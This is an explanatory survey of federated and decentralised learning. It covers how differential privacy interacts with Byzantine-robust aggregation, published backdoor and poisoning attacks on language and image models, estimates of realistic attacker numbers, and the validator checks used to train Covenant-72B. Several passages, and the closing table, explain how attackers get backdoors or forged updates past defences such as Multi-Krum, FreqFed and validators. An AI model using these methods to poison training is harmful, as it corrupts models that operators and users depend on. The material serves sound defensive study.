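Differential privacy compares the results of training on two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in one person's data. Training has to be partly random, so each dataset can lead to many different models. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set of possible results O,

P[M(D) is in O] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in O] + δ

Suppose training without Anna's data has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model that completes "Anna has" with "diabetes". If ε (epsilon) is 1 and δ (delta) is negligible, adding her data can raise that chance to at most 2.7 per cent. A smaller ε gives more privacy. δ is an allowance for cases that break the limit, and researchers typically set it to 0.0001 or less.

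"One person's data" can mean a single training example or everything a client holds. For a phone, it makes sense to protect everything the client holds. Protecting only single examples may be too little for a hospital as well. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* that a specialised hospital's records resemble one another. Noise that hides any one record may not hide what the records have in common.

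### Clipping and adding noise

The usual recipe has two steps. The first is to clip each update to a maximum length C, so that replacing one client's update changes the sum of all the updates by at most 2C. The second is to add normally distributed noise to every parameter. For a single round, a formula in Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, gives a sufficient standard deviation:

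s = 2C × √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε

With C = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, s is 19.4. Each further round reveals a little more about the data, so the noise has to grow roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, and a hundred rounds need about ten times as much as one.

A trusted server can add this noise once, to the sum. With 1,000 clients, the average then contains noise of 19.4/1,000 = 0.019 per parameter. If the clients don't trust the server, each has to add the full amount to its own update. The 1,000 separate noises partly cancel in the average, but leave 19.4/√1,000 = 0.61 per parameter, 32 times as much.

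Researchers disagree about whether it is realistic to assume a server that everyone trusts with their data. Guerraoui and colleagues consider this assumption impractical. Xiang and colleagues argue that in healthcare and finance the server's operator is legally accountable, and that the main threat comes from outsiders and other clients.

### Why privacy can limit a dishonest client

Differential privacy limits how much any one client can change the model, whether or not that client is honest. Suppose that training without the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of producing a model with a certain backdoor. With ε = 1, the attacker can raise this to at most 2.7 per cent, whatever it sends, because the server clips forged updates like any others.

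Several attackers can do more. Replacing two clients takes two steps, and each step can multiply the probability by e^ε. For k attackers, chaining the definition k times gives

P[with attackers] ≤ e^(kε) × P[without attackers] + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

This extension is called group privacy. The table shows the highest possible chance of the backdoor if it would otherwise be 1 per cent and δ is negligible.

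| Attackers | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 1.2% | 7.4% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 55% |
| 5 | 1.6% | No limit |
| 10 | 2.7% | No limit |
| 50 | No limit | No limit |

With ε = 5, the formula sets no limit even on a single attacker.

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) develops this argument for poisoned training examples. As the theory predicts, private training methods became vulnerable in its experiments once the attacker could poison enough examples. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) extends the idea to federated learning and derives guarantees against backdoors.

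These guarantees require the server to enforce the clipping and noise, because a dishonest client asked to add its own noise can leave it out. They must also cover whole clients, because if ε protects only single examples, a client with 600 invented examples counts as a group of 600.

### Tests against backdoors

In practice, clipping and noise might stop an attack even when the formula gives no guarantee. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this in 2018 on their word-prediction model and found that the backdoor still worked if the attacker controlled at least 5 per cent of the clients in a round. Tighter clipping and stronger noise stopped it, but also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

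Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) reported more hopeful results in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They trained a digit recogniser on the handwriting of 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. The attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s, while honest clients could hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s. About 90 per cent of honest updates had a length below 2. Limiting updates to a length of 3 largely stopped an attacker who took part in every round and knew the limit, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. A limit of 5 was not enough, but adding a little noise weakened the attack further.

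Sun and colleagues chose the amount of noise to stop attacks, but it was too small to give meaningful privacy. Researchers call this "weak" differential privacy. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) compares it with stronger noise added by clients. For one backdoor in a model trained on Reddit comments, the success rate was about 62 per cent with clipping alone, 57 per cent with clipping and weak noise, and 45 per cent with client-side noise at ε = 1.7. In another test, client-side noise at ε = 3 cut ordinary accuracy to 62 per cent, well below the accuracy with clipping or weak noise.

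*Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) describes backdoors that use inputs honest clients would rarely have, so their updates would seldom undo the attack. In one example, the attacker labelled photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. An attacker who took part once every ten rounds and kept the norm of its updates small got these backdoors past clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median.

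More noise did stop the airline backdoor, but it also lowered the model's accuracy, most of all on Southwest planes. Robust aggregation rules have the same drawback. The attack became weaker when honest clients also had pictures of these planes, though it was still fairly strong when they held half of the pictures.

### When attackers skip the noise

Tests so far have not settled whether noise also interferes with other defences. Li, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Your Privacy My Cloak* (2026), using clients that add noise to protect individual examples. In one experiment, 6 of the 30 clients in each round tried to plant a backdoor in a digit recogniser, with ε = 5. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, in per cent.

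| Defence | How it filters updates | Attackers add noise | Attackers skip noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 97 | 100 |
| DeepSight | Tests how each client's model behaves | 96 | 11 |
| Flame | Removes updates that point in unusual directions | 69 | 11 |
| Multi-Krum | Keeps the updates closest to the others | 77 | 100 |
| MESAS | Compares updates on six statistical measures | 80 | 100 |
| FreqFed | Groups updates by their main frequencies | 12 | 100 |
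| FLShield | Lets clients test one another's models and vote | 82 | 92 |

At this privacy level, noise alone hardly reduced the attackers' success, even when they added it. It had more effect at ε = 1, where their success rate without a defence was 77 per cent.

Skipping the privacy noise made the attackers easier for DeepSight and Flame to detect, but it helped them get past Multi-Krum and FreqFed, which kept 98 per cent of the attackers' updates and only 42 per cent of the honest ones. This is probably because the noise scatters the honest updates while the attackers' updates lie close together, so the honest clients look like outliers.

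Li and colleagues then let the attackers coordinate, so that each false update looked like an honest one with noise. In the same experiment, the backdoor worked at least 98 per cent of the time against each of the six defences. Across four datasets, it worked 90 per cent of the time on average, compared with 58 per cent for attackers who added ordinary noise and 52 per cent for those who added none. Every countermeasure that Li and colleagues tried reduced accuracy or privacy.

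### How noise hides a lie

Suppose a model has a million parameters, and every honest client computes the same gradient, of length 1. Each client then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every parameter. As in the earlier example of Krum's weakness, each update ends up about 10 away from the true gradient, or ten times the gradient's length, and about 14 away from every other update.

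Plain averaging can still recover the gradient if there are enough clients. With 10,000 honest clients, the noise in the average has a length of only 0.1. But a robust rule has to compare individual updates before averaging reduces their noise.

An attacker who can estimate the gradient may send −9 times that gradient. This forgery is 10 away from the true gradient, and so also about 14 away from each honest update. If 10 of 100 clients send it, Multi-Krum with m = 90 keeps all ten forgeries, because the identical copies make one another look central, and discards ten honest updates instead. In the direction of the honest gradient, the result is

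(80 × 1 − 10 × 9) / 90 = −0.11

so the model moves slightly the wrong way. Without the noise, the honest updates would be identical and Multi-Krum would reject every forgery.

The same weakness affects simple surveys. Suppose 1,000 people answer a yes-or-no question, each giving the true answer with probability 0.55 and the opposite answer otherwise. If the truth is "no" for everyone, about 45 per cent will say yes. The analyst corrects for this by subtracting 0.45 and dividing by 0.1, which gives about zero. If 50 people lie and always say yes, the share rises to 47.75 per cent and the corrected estimate to 27.5 per cent. If the other 950 had all answered truthfully, the same 50 people could have raised the estimate to only 5 per cent.

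*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) proves that this vulnerability affects every method in which people add their own noise and answer once, independently. When privacy is strong or there are many possible answers, a small fraction of liars can completely hide the true pattern.

### How large a batch would be enough?

Guerraoui and colleagues examined what client-side noise does to the standard proofs for robust rules. Those proofs require the honest updates to be close together compared with the length of the true gradient g:

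√(V + d × s²) / ‖g‖ ≤ k

V is the variance of the honest gradients before noise, d is the number of parameters, s is the noise per parameter, and k depends on the rule and the number of bad clients. In the million-parameter example, V is 0 and the left side is 10. For minimum-diameter averaging, k is (n − f)/(√8 × f), or about 3.2 when 10 of 100 clients are bad. The proof therefore fails with 10 bad clients and would work only with three or fewer.

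Larger batches reduce the noise each client needs when the aim is to protect single examples. One example has only 1/b of the influence on an average over b examples, so s can shrink in proportion to 1/b. The total noise grows with √d, so the batch size has to grow with √d too. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, Guerraoui and colleagues calculated that each client would need batches of more than 5,000 examples.

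They also trained a phishing detector with only 69 parameters, using 11 workers, five of them dishonest. Batches of 10 were enough for ordinary training, and batches of 50 were enough for training with either privacy or robustness alone. Training with both required batches of 500.

However, the inequality is only a sufficient condition, so a rule that fails it may still work. These results show that the older proofs no longer apply, but they do not prove the goal impossible.

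### A joint limit on privacy, robustness and accuracy

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, found a limit that applies to every method. They assumed that the server follows the procedure but may try to learn about people's data, so each client has to protect its own examples. If every client has m examples, the honest clients' final loss must exceed its lowest possible value by at least a constant times

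d / (ε²nm²) + (f/n) × 1 / (ε²m²) + (f/n) × G²

leaving out logarithmic factors. Each term has a different cause:

- d/(ε²nm²) is the cost of privacy when everyone is honest. It rises with the number of parameters and falls as more clients join.
- (f/n) × 1/(ε²m²) is the extra cost of having privacy and robustness together. More clients do not reduce it if the same proportion of them are bad.
- (f/n) × G² is the cost of bad clients when honest clients have different data. It remains even without any noise.

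Privacy adds error on its own, and combining it with robustness to bad clients adds more. Doubling the number of examples per client cuts both errors to a quarter. The error from privacy alone is d/f times the extra error from the combination, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of bad clients. With a million parameters and ten bad clients, it is 100,000 times as large, so the extra error hardly matters.

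A server can achieve this only with a suitable rule. The guarantees for the coordinate-wise and geometric medians have an extra factor of d in the joint term, which would make that term ten times as large as the error from privacy alone in this example. Allouah and colleagues therefore designed a rule called smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA). For every group of n − f updates, it measures the variance in the direction where the group varies most, then averages the group for which this variance is smallest.

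This works because honest noise spreads over many directions, whereas forged updates have to concentrate in one direction to do harm. In the earlier example, the noise in 90 honest updates has a total variance of 100, spread almost evenly over 89 directions, so the variance in any one direction is only about 1.1. The group Multi-Krum chose, which includes ten forgeries, has a variance of about 10 along the gradient, so SMEA would reject it.

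Checking every group is impractical when there are many clients. The exact limit also applies only when privacy is very strong, with ε below about 0.007 for 100 clients with 1,000 examples each. A looser version of the limit does not need this condition. For a class of simple, bowl-shaped loss functions, Allouah and colleagues proved that their method comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit.

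Differential privacy can severely weaken an ordinary robust rule. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) reports a small experiment in which attackers reduced the F1 score for detecting a rare category from 0.72 to 0.03 under plain averaging. A robust method raised it to 0.39, but adding privacy noise lowered it to 0.12. The trimmed mean's advantage shrank once ε fell below about 10, because the noise disturbed the order of the values that the trimmed mean sorts.

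The joint limit concerns loss on the training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studies the gap between that loss and the loss on new data. When privacy is weak and some clients are Byzantine, more noise widens the gap. When privacy is strong enough that attackers can no longer tell whether a particular example was in the training data, more noise narrows it. A model with a narrow gap can still be bad, since one that has learned nothing does equally badly on training data and new data.

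### When the server adds the noise

Privacy and robustness conflict much less if clients trust the server, because the server can compare the original updates, choose a robust result and only then add noise. Allouah and colleagues cite work from 2022 showing that privacy and robustness can even help each other in this setting.

The usual amount of noise still isn't enough to protect privacy with every robust rule. Suppose five clients send 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. If one of the zeros becomes a 10, the average rises from 4 to 6, but the median jumps from 0 to 10. Hiding that client's contribution therefore takes five times as much noise with the median as with the average.

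Xiang and colleagues reduce these jumps by mixing each client's update with the server's previous result before applying the robust rule. If the previous result makes up 90 per cent of the mixture, the jump of 10 shrinks to 1. They proved that, for bowl-shaped losses, their method achieves the best possible error apart from constant factors. The squared gradient that remains after training is proportional to

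(f/n) × G² + (1 + f/n) × dG² log(1/δ) / (ε²(n − f)²)

This result covers the privacy of whole clients, so the number of examples per client does not appear in it. Fewer than half the clients can be bad, so the factor 1 + f/n is always below 1.5, and bad clients add little to the error caused by privacy.

### Noise that clients share

In *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025) found a compromise for cases where clients do not fully trust the server. As in secure aggregation, each pair of clients shares a secret seed and uses it to generate random numbers that cancel in the sum.

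Suppose 100 clients each need noise of about 1 per parameter. If each pair shares noise of 0.1, each client's update contains 99 of these shared pieces, which add up to √99 × 0.1, or about 1. The shared pieces cancel in the average. Each client also adds 0.1 of its own noise, which leaves only 0.1/√100 = 0.01 in the average. If every client had added independent noise of 1 instead, the average would contain noise of 0.1.

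Unlike in secure aggregation, the server can still compare the noisy updates and apply a robust rule. Allouah and colleagues use CAF, a faster relative of SMEA. CAF finds the direction in which the updates vary most, reduces the weight of those furthest out in that direction, and repeats this at most 2f times.

The server has to follow the procedure, but it may try to work out people's data, and dishonest clients may help it by revealing their seeds. The seeds that honest clients share with one another must stay secret. Dishonest clients can also refuse to cancel the noise they share with honest ones, so the error grows with f. The table compares the error from privacy noise for models with many parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors.

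| Who adds the noise | Error is proportional to | Relative error with n = 100, f = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | d/(n²ε²) | 1 |
| Clients with shared seeds | (f + 1)d/(n²ε²) | 11 |
| Each client independently | d/(nε²) | 100 |

If a tenth of the clients are dishonest, the shared seeds can reduce this error by a factor of about ten at most, however many clients take part. The method suits hospitals better than phones because phones drop out more often, and a client that drops out also leaves its shared noise in the total.

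In tests with 100 clients, five of which used the *A Little Is Enough* attack, the method reached 83 per cent accuracy on handwritten digits and 72 per cent on pictures of clothes. Plain averaging did equally well with a trusted server and no attackers. When each client added independent noise, plain averaging reached only about 30 per cent, even with no attackers. When the five attackers revealed their seeds to the server, the method's accuracy on digits fell by 8 points because the honest clients had to add more noise.

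The privacy guarantee in these tests was very weak. For the digits, ε was between 26 and 28, which allows one client's data to make an outcome hundreds of billions of times more likely. For the clothes, ε was nearly 40. The experiments show that shared noise can preserve accuracy under attack, but they don't show that it can also provide meaningful privacy.

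## How many dishonest clients should a deployed system expect?

A service that trains on millions of phones should probably expect well under 1 per cent of them to be dishonest, if it can keep out fake devices. A group of ten hospitals will usually have no dishonest member, but a single one would supply a tenth of the updates in every round. Research on attacks has often assumed that 20 to 50 per cent of clients are dishonest, but reaching that share in a large system would be very expensive for an attacker.

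### The arithmetic of random selection

Suppose 100 million phones are eligible and the server picks 1,000 at random for each round. An attacker who controls one phone would take part, on average, once every 100,000 rounds. Since training rarely lasts more than 10,000 rounds, about nine in ten such attackers would never take part.

An attacker who controls 0.1 per cent of the phones has 100,000 of them, and a round then contains one on average. The chance that a round contains none is

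0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 63 per cent of rounds contain at least one. More than ten would turn up in only about one round in 100 million, so a trimmed mean with f set to 10 would almost never face more dishonest phones than it allows for.

The chance that a round contains at least one dishonest phone, given in the table, also depends on the number of phones per round. Simulations often use about 50 phones per round, while Google used 6,500 for its Japanese keyboard model.

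| Dishonest share of all phones | 50 per round | 1,000 per round | 6,500 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 9.5% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 63% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 39% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Under plain averaging, one dishonest phone can ruin a round, so larger rounds give an attacker more opportunities. If the server clips the updates, larger rounds are no worse on average, because the dishonest share of the updates stays the same.

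### Phones that take part more often than chance

Real systems do not pick phones uniformly, and an attacker may be able to exploit this. *Training Production Language Models without Memorizing User Data* (Ramaswamy, Thakkar and colleagues, 2020) describes a test in which Google added 189 simulated phones to the training of a Spanish next-word model on real users' phones. Each of the 2,000 rounds used 20,000 of an estimated 4 million phones. Each simulated phone took part about 1,150 times, compared with the roughly ten times expected under uniform selection.

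They made up only 0.005 per cent of the population but supplied about 0.5 per cent of the updates, because they were always available and ignored Google's scheduling system. A real phone has to be idle, charging and on wi-fi to take part, and the scheduling system then makes it wait before it can take part again.

An attacker could easily keep a phone plugged in, but could ignore the schedule only if the server didn't enforce it. With the same advantage in the 100-million-phone example, an attacker would need about 870 phones, instead of 100,000, to supply one update per round.

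Google ran the test to see whether the model would memorise private text. Each simulated phone held 200 sentences, some or all of them copies of a phrase of five random words. The server clipped the updates and added noise. The model memorised none of the nine phrases that were each on only one phone, even when that phone held 200 copies. But it memorised all six phrases that appeared at least 14 times on each of 16 phones. For each of the six, the correct last three words were among the model's five most likely completions of the first two.

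This was not an attack, but someone who wanted a keyboard to suggest a slogan could use much the same method. At the ordinary rate of participation, they would need about 1,840 real phones, or 0.05 per cent of the population, to match the 16 simulated ones.

### The case for expecting very few

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021) that production systems face far fewer dishonest clients than attack papers assume. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control about 250 million phones to have 25 per cent of its clients.

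Shejwalkar and colleagues allowed for up to 0.1 per cent of clients poisoning their data, but only 0.01 per cent forging updates, which requires control of a phone's software. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them. Controlling 0.01 per cent of 100 million clients would take 10,000 phones, which would cost about $250,000. The attacker would also have to evade security checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. They point out that anyone with this much access to people's phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

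They tested these shares on handwriting divided among 34,000 simulated clients, photographs among 1,000, and shopping records among 5,000. The server picked 25 or 50 clients per round. These are the accuracies, in per cent, under plain averaging:

| Data | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% forge updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| Photographs | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
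| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The figures in the last column may be unreliable. For the handwriting dataset, the paper elsewhere reports a loss of about 2 points from forged updates, rather than the 10 shown in the table. For the other two datasets, 0.01 per cent of clients is less than one client, so those figures must involve some approximation.

Simple defences prevented most of the damage. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, accuracy fell by no more than about 1 point at these shares, and usually by less than 1 point even when 1 per cent of clients were dishonest. Over 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent of clients forging updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that clipping, which needs the least computation of the three, is enough to protect a production system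 against attacks that aim to lower its general accuracy.

They also concluded that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, which is harder to accept. Their handwriting test collected 25,000 updates over 500 rounds, so at 0.01 per cent only two or three would have been forged. The Japanese keyboard model received 19.5 million updates, of which the same share would be 1,950. In their own experiments, larger rounds made forged updates more damaging under plain averaging.

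The scoring also favoured the defender, because it used the model's highest accuracy in any round, even if an attack ruined the model later. A server could save every version and release the best one, but it would need a reliable way to tell which one was best.

### Fake phones and tampered software

The estimates by Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the service already keeps out fake clients. Without that protection, an attacker can create fake clients instead of breaking into people's phones. Cao and Gong describe in *MPAF* (2022) how one computer can run many emulated Android phones, each of which the attacker fully controls.

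*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of fake clients with that of compromised ones, real clients that an attacker has taken over. It assumes that criminals sell access to hijacked devices for $1 each, and that one device in 100 has the target app and useful data. A compromised client therefore costs $100 and a fake one $1.

They also tested a mixture, in which the attacker uses data from a few compromised clients to generate realistic data for the fake ones. The table shows the percentage accuracy of a photograph classifier in a federation that began with 1,000 clients.

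| Attacker's clients | Clipping, 10% dishonest | Cost | Median, 20% dishonest | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fake | 52.5 | $112 | 32.8 | $251 |
| 1 compromised, the rest fake | 49.5 | $111 | 13.3 | $250 |
| 3 compromised, the rest fake | 46.2 | $300 | 11.7 | $300 |
| 5 compromised, the rest fake | 44.8 | $500 | 11.5 | $500 |
| All compromised | 41.7 | $10,000 | 10.6 | $20,000 |

Guessing among ten categories would score 10 per cent. The mixed attack cost a few hundred dollars and did nearly as much damage to the median as an attack costing $20,000.

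The attack is this cheap partly because the federation is so small. At $1 per fake client, making up 10 per cent of a system with 100 million real phones would cost an attacker about $11 million, and making up 0.1 per cent would cost about $100,000. The server would also have to accept the fakes. Mozaffari and colleagues consider this unrealistic for Gboard and Siri, which have strong protections, but plausible for apps built on less secure platforms and for networks of cameras or routers.

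Social networks are another possible target. Shejwalkar and colleagues cite a report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019. In their view, a service with millions of fake accounts should improve its identity checks before using federated learning. One such check, attestation, verifies that a phone is a genuine device running approved software. This should exclude emulators, but a genuine phone with poisoned data could still pass.

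An attacker could also reach many real phones at once through malware or a tampered software update. *XFED* (2026) describes this as a more realistic way to control a large share of clients than creating fake ones. If a tampered update reached 1 per cent of 100 million phones, a round of 1,000 phones would include ten compromised ones on average. In the attack that *XFED* proposes, each phone creates its own harmful update, so the phones would not need to coordinate.

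Shejwalkar and colleagues reply that an insider who could alter an app on that scale could probably control the federated server as well, and no aggregation rule protects against a dishonest server. Their argument is less convincing if the attacker tampers with a component that the developer gets from another company, since that gives no obvious access to the server.

### How tests of defences mislead

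A realistic number of dishonest clients is only useful for planning if the published tests show what a defence can withstand. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers on defences and found several common weaknesses:

- About 30 per cent used only MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that is unusually easy to learn.
- About half gave every client a similar mixture of data.
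- About 40 per cent used simple attacks, such as random noise or reversed labels.
- About 40 per cent had clients send one gradient per round instead of using federated averaging, which learns faster.
- Only 24 per cent tested a cross-device system, and only 4 per cent measured how well the model worked for individual clients.

Khan and colleagues then retested three defences, mostly with 20 per cent of clients dishonest. When the defence was the trimmed mean, an attack that Fang and colleagues published in 2020 reduced accuracy by at most about 2 points on MNIST, but by up to 50 points on small photographs.

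FLDetector, the second defence, predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and removes clients whose updates differ too much from the prediction. It caught every attacker on MNIST and on pictures of clothes, but none on handwriting divided by writer, where honest updates varied more. Khan and colleagues also designed an attack against FLDetector, and at least some attackers went undetected in all but one of the tested settings.

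The third defence, FedRecover, is meant to repair a model after an attack by estimating what the honest updates would have been. It almost fully restored the digit model, but left the handwriting and photograph models 11 and 19 points below their original accuracy.

The way researchers divide a dataset can also change the result. One popular method gives clients equal amounts of data and usually some of every category. Another, based on the Dirichlet distribution, gives some clients far more data than others and leaves many without certain categories, as tends to happen with real users. Khan and colleagues tested the trimmed mean on pictures of clothes with both methods. As they made the data more uneven, accuracy under attack fell from 84 to 75 per cent with the first method and from 80 to 59 per cent with the second. Without an attack, accuracy stayed at 84 per cent or higher. A stronger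 attack lowered accuracy on the most uneven Dirichlet data from 59 to 51 per cent.

Some corrections make attacks look less dangerous. In an earlier MNIST experiment, clients sent one gradient per round for 2,000 rounds, and the attack cut accuracy from 96 to 81 per cent. With federated averaging, training took 50 rounds and accuracy fell only from 98 to 96 per cent, because the attackers had fewer rounds in which to attack.

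The largest test trained a language model on posts by about 300,000 Stack Overflow users, with 50 users per round and plain averaging. The attack did serious damage when 20 per cent of users were dishonest, but had no effect below 2 per cent. This result probably depends on the attack, since even one dishonest user who knows the others' updates can control a plain average in any round they join.

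### Backdoors with realistic participation

An attacker with few clients may do better to plant a backdoor than to ruin the whole model. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) retested six backdoor attacks in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, with 1 to 10 per cent of clients dishonest. The server picked ten of the 100 clients at random each round, so the attackers could not choose when to take part. Some earlier studies had assumed a fixed number of attackers in every round. For a 99 per cent chance of at least four attackers among the ten, about 70 of the 100 clients would have to be dishonest.

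Chen and colleagues also simulated uneven data, slow devices and lost connections, and averaged each backdoor's success over the last tenth of training. Several attacks worked almost perfectly on many datasets under the usual, more generous assumptions, but results varied widely under realistic ones. Several attacks still worked well on photographs and two collections of text. On one set of tabular records, a backdoor for rare inputs kept working while three others mostly failed. On another, a backdoor worked at one share of dishonest clients, but the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, so an operator would probably have noticed.

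The attackers in these tests did not scale up their updates. Chen and colleagues consider scaling unrealistic because it harms ordinary accuracy, and because more than half of the industrial platforms they examined do not hide individual updates from the server. But a server with access to individual updates still has to reject or clip the oversized ones, and only three of the 14 federated platforms and simulators they list offer a robust aggregation rule.

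Scaling could therefore still work on a poorly protected system. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that one scaled update late in training can plant a backdoor under plain averaging. If 0.01 per cent of phones are dishonest and the server picks 1,000 per round, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one dishonest phone takes part in the last 20 rounds. If the server clipped updates, an attacker would need to take part much more often.

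### One hospital in ten

One dishonest hospital in ten supplies as large a share of the updates as 10 million dishonest phones out of 100 million would.

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that forged updates are nevertheless an unrealistic threat in cross-silo learning. An outsider would have to break into a professionally maintained computer system and stay there during training. A dishonest member would risk breaking its contract and facing criminal charges. They therefore tested only poisoned data from individual customers or patients, in a federation of 50 organisations, and found no effect even under plain averaging. The result does not show whether a dishonest organisation, such as a hospital, could do harm.

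Even if such a hospital is unlikely, an average can be a poor guide to the risk. Suppose each of ten hospitals independently has a 2 per cent chance of coming under an attacker's control during a project. The expected share of dishonest hospitals is 2 per cent, but the actual share is zero in 82 per cent of projects and at least 10 per cent in the rest. The group therefore has to decide whether to guard against one dishonest member with a robust rule, which may also reduce the influence of an honest hospital with unusual patients.

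### Would anyone notice an attack?

An operator may not know whether anyone has attacked its system. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85 per cent accuracy but reaches only about 80 because of an attack. The operator has no other model to compare it with, so it may assume that 80 per cent is the best it can do. A backdoor may not affect measured accuracy at all. If the server uses secure aggregation and keeps no client identifiers, investigators may have no individual updates to examine.

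A lack of public reports would therefore be weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose operators discover and disclose one attack in 20. After ten attacks, there would be a 60 per cent chance that the public had heard of none. But a lack of reports does not suggest that attacks are common either, especially if criminals can make more money in other ways.

An operator can measure how vulnerable its system is by adding simulated phones, as Google did. If a few of them can teach the model a harmless phrase, an attacker with as many phones, taking part as often, could probably teach it a harmful one. The operator could then lower the clipping limit or restrict how often each phone takes part, and repeat the test.

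## What changes when the data is public but the workers are strangers?

When the training data is public, whoever runs the training can test each worker's update on the data assigned to that worker. A federated server cannot do this, because its clients' data is private. Several groups now train language models on public text, using computers that volunteers or paid strangers connect over the internet. These workers can fail, cheat or leave without warning.

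### Approved participants and open runs

The simplest precaution is to choose the workers. INTELLECT-1, a language model with 10 billion parameters, was trained on up to 14 machines at a time. Its developers admitted only approved participants, as Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) note in *Covenant-72B*. This resembles a cross-silo project, in which all the members know who the others are.

Their own model, Covenant-72B, has 72 billion parameters, and anyone with at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which are data-centre chips, could help train it. At least 70 participants contributed. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It is therefore years behind the best models, but thousands of times larger than the keyboard models in Google's federated system.

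A blockchain called Bittensor registers the workers and pays them in cryptocurrency. Payment gives people a new reason to be dishonest, which is to get paid for work they haven't done. That might tempt many more strangers than ruining a language model would.

### How Covenant-72B checks its workers

Each round has five steps:

1. Assignment. Every worker has its own portion of the public text, which may overlap with other workers' portions.
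2. Training. The worker takes 30 training steps in 20 minutes, using about 11.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words).
3. Upload. It compresses its update to less than a hundredth of the original size and puts it in online storage that every participant can read.
4. Checking. A machine called a validator tests some of the updates and selects up to 20.
5. Averaging. Every worker downloads the selected updates, scales them to their median length, averages them and applies the result to its own copy of the model.

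The validator uses a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* and first used to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Its main test measures how far an update improves the model:

score = loss before the update − loss after a small step along it

The step is shorter than a real training step. One worker's update is noisier than an average of many, so a long step could make even a good update look harmful.

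Scores for the same worker can vary greatly between rounds, so the validator uses them only to rank the workers it tests together. It uses these rankings to update a rating for each worker, similar to a chess rating.

A worker could get a good score by copying someone else's update. The validator therefore scores each update twice, once on the worker's assigned text and once on other text. If an update lowers the loss by 0.012 on the assigned text and by 0.010 on the other text, the worker probably trained on its assignment, because models usually improve most on text they have just learned from. A copied update should do about equally well on both.

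One comparison is weak evidence, so the validator records +1 when the model improves more on the assigned text and −1 when it improves less, and keeps a running average. If an honest worker gets +1 in 80 per cent of tests, its average approaches 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier gets +1 about half the time, so its average stays near zero. The validator multiplies this average by the worker's rating, which leaves the copier with almost no score and no pay.

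The same comparison makes it harder for one worker to pose as several. Someone who registers twice and sends the same update under both names will probably fail, because each name has its own assignment. The payment formula in the 2025 run also favoured one strong worker over several weak ones. It subtracted the lowest score in the group from each worker's score and squared the result. A worker 4 points above the lowest score therefore had a claim of 16, while two workers who were each 2 points above it had a combined claim of 8.

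Gauntlet also has quick checks, which the validator can apply to many more workers. It penalises updates that arrive late or in the wrong format. Workers also send a few of their current parameters, so the validator can check whether their copy of the model is up to date. In the 2025 run, every training step changed each parameter by exactly the learning rate, so the validator could estimate how many steps a worker had missed. A worker that was more than about three steps out of sync failed the check. Each failure cut the running average by a quarter, so five in a row would leave 24 per cent of it.

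### What might get past the validator

The table lists the main faults and lies, the check that should expose each one, and a way the fault or lie might still get past that check. Some entries in the last column follow from the design and are not reported attacks.

| What the worker does | Check | How it might still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Trains on an outdated model | Comparison of a few parameters | The worker is only slightly out of date |
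| Sends a random or reversed update | Loss on public text | The validator does not test it that round |
| Copies another worker | Loss on assigned and other text | The worker also trains briefly on its own assignment |
| Sends an enormous update | Scaling to the median length | The direction of the update still counts |
| Plants a backdoor | None aimed at it | The update also improves the model on ordinary text |

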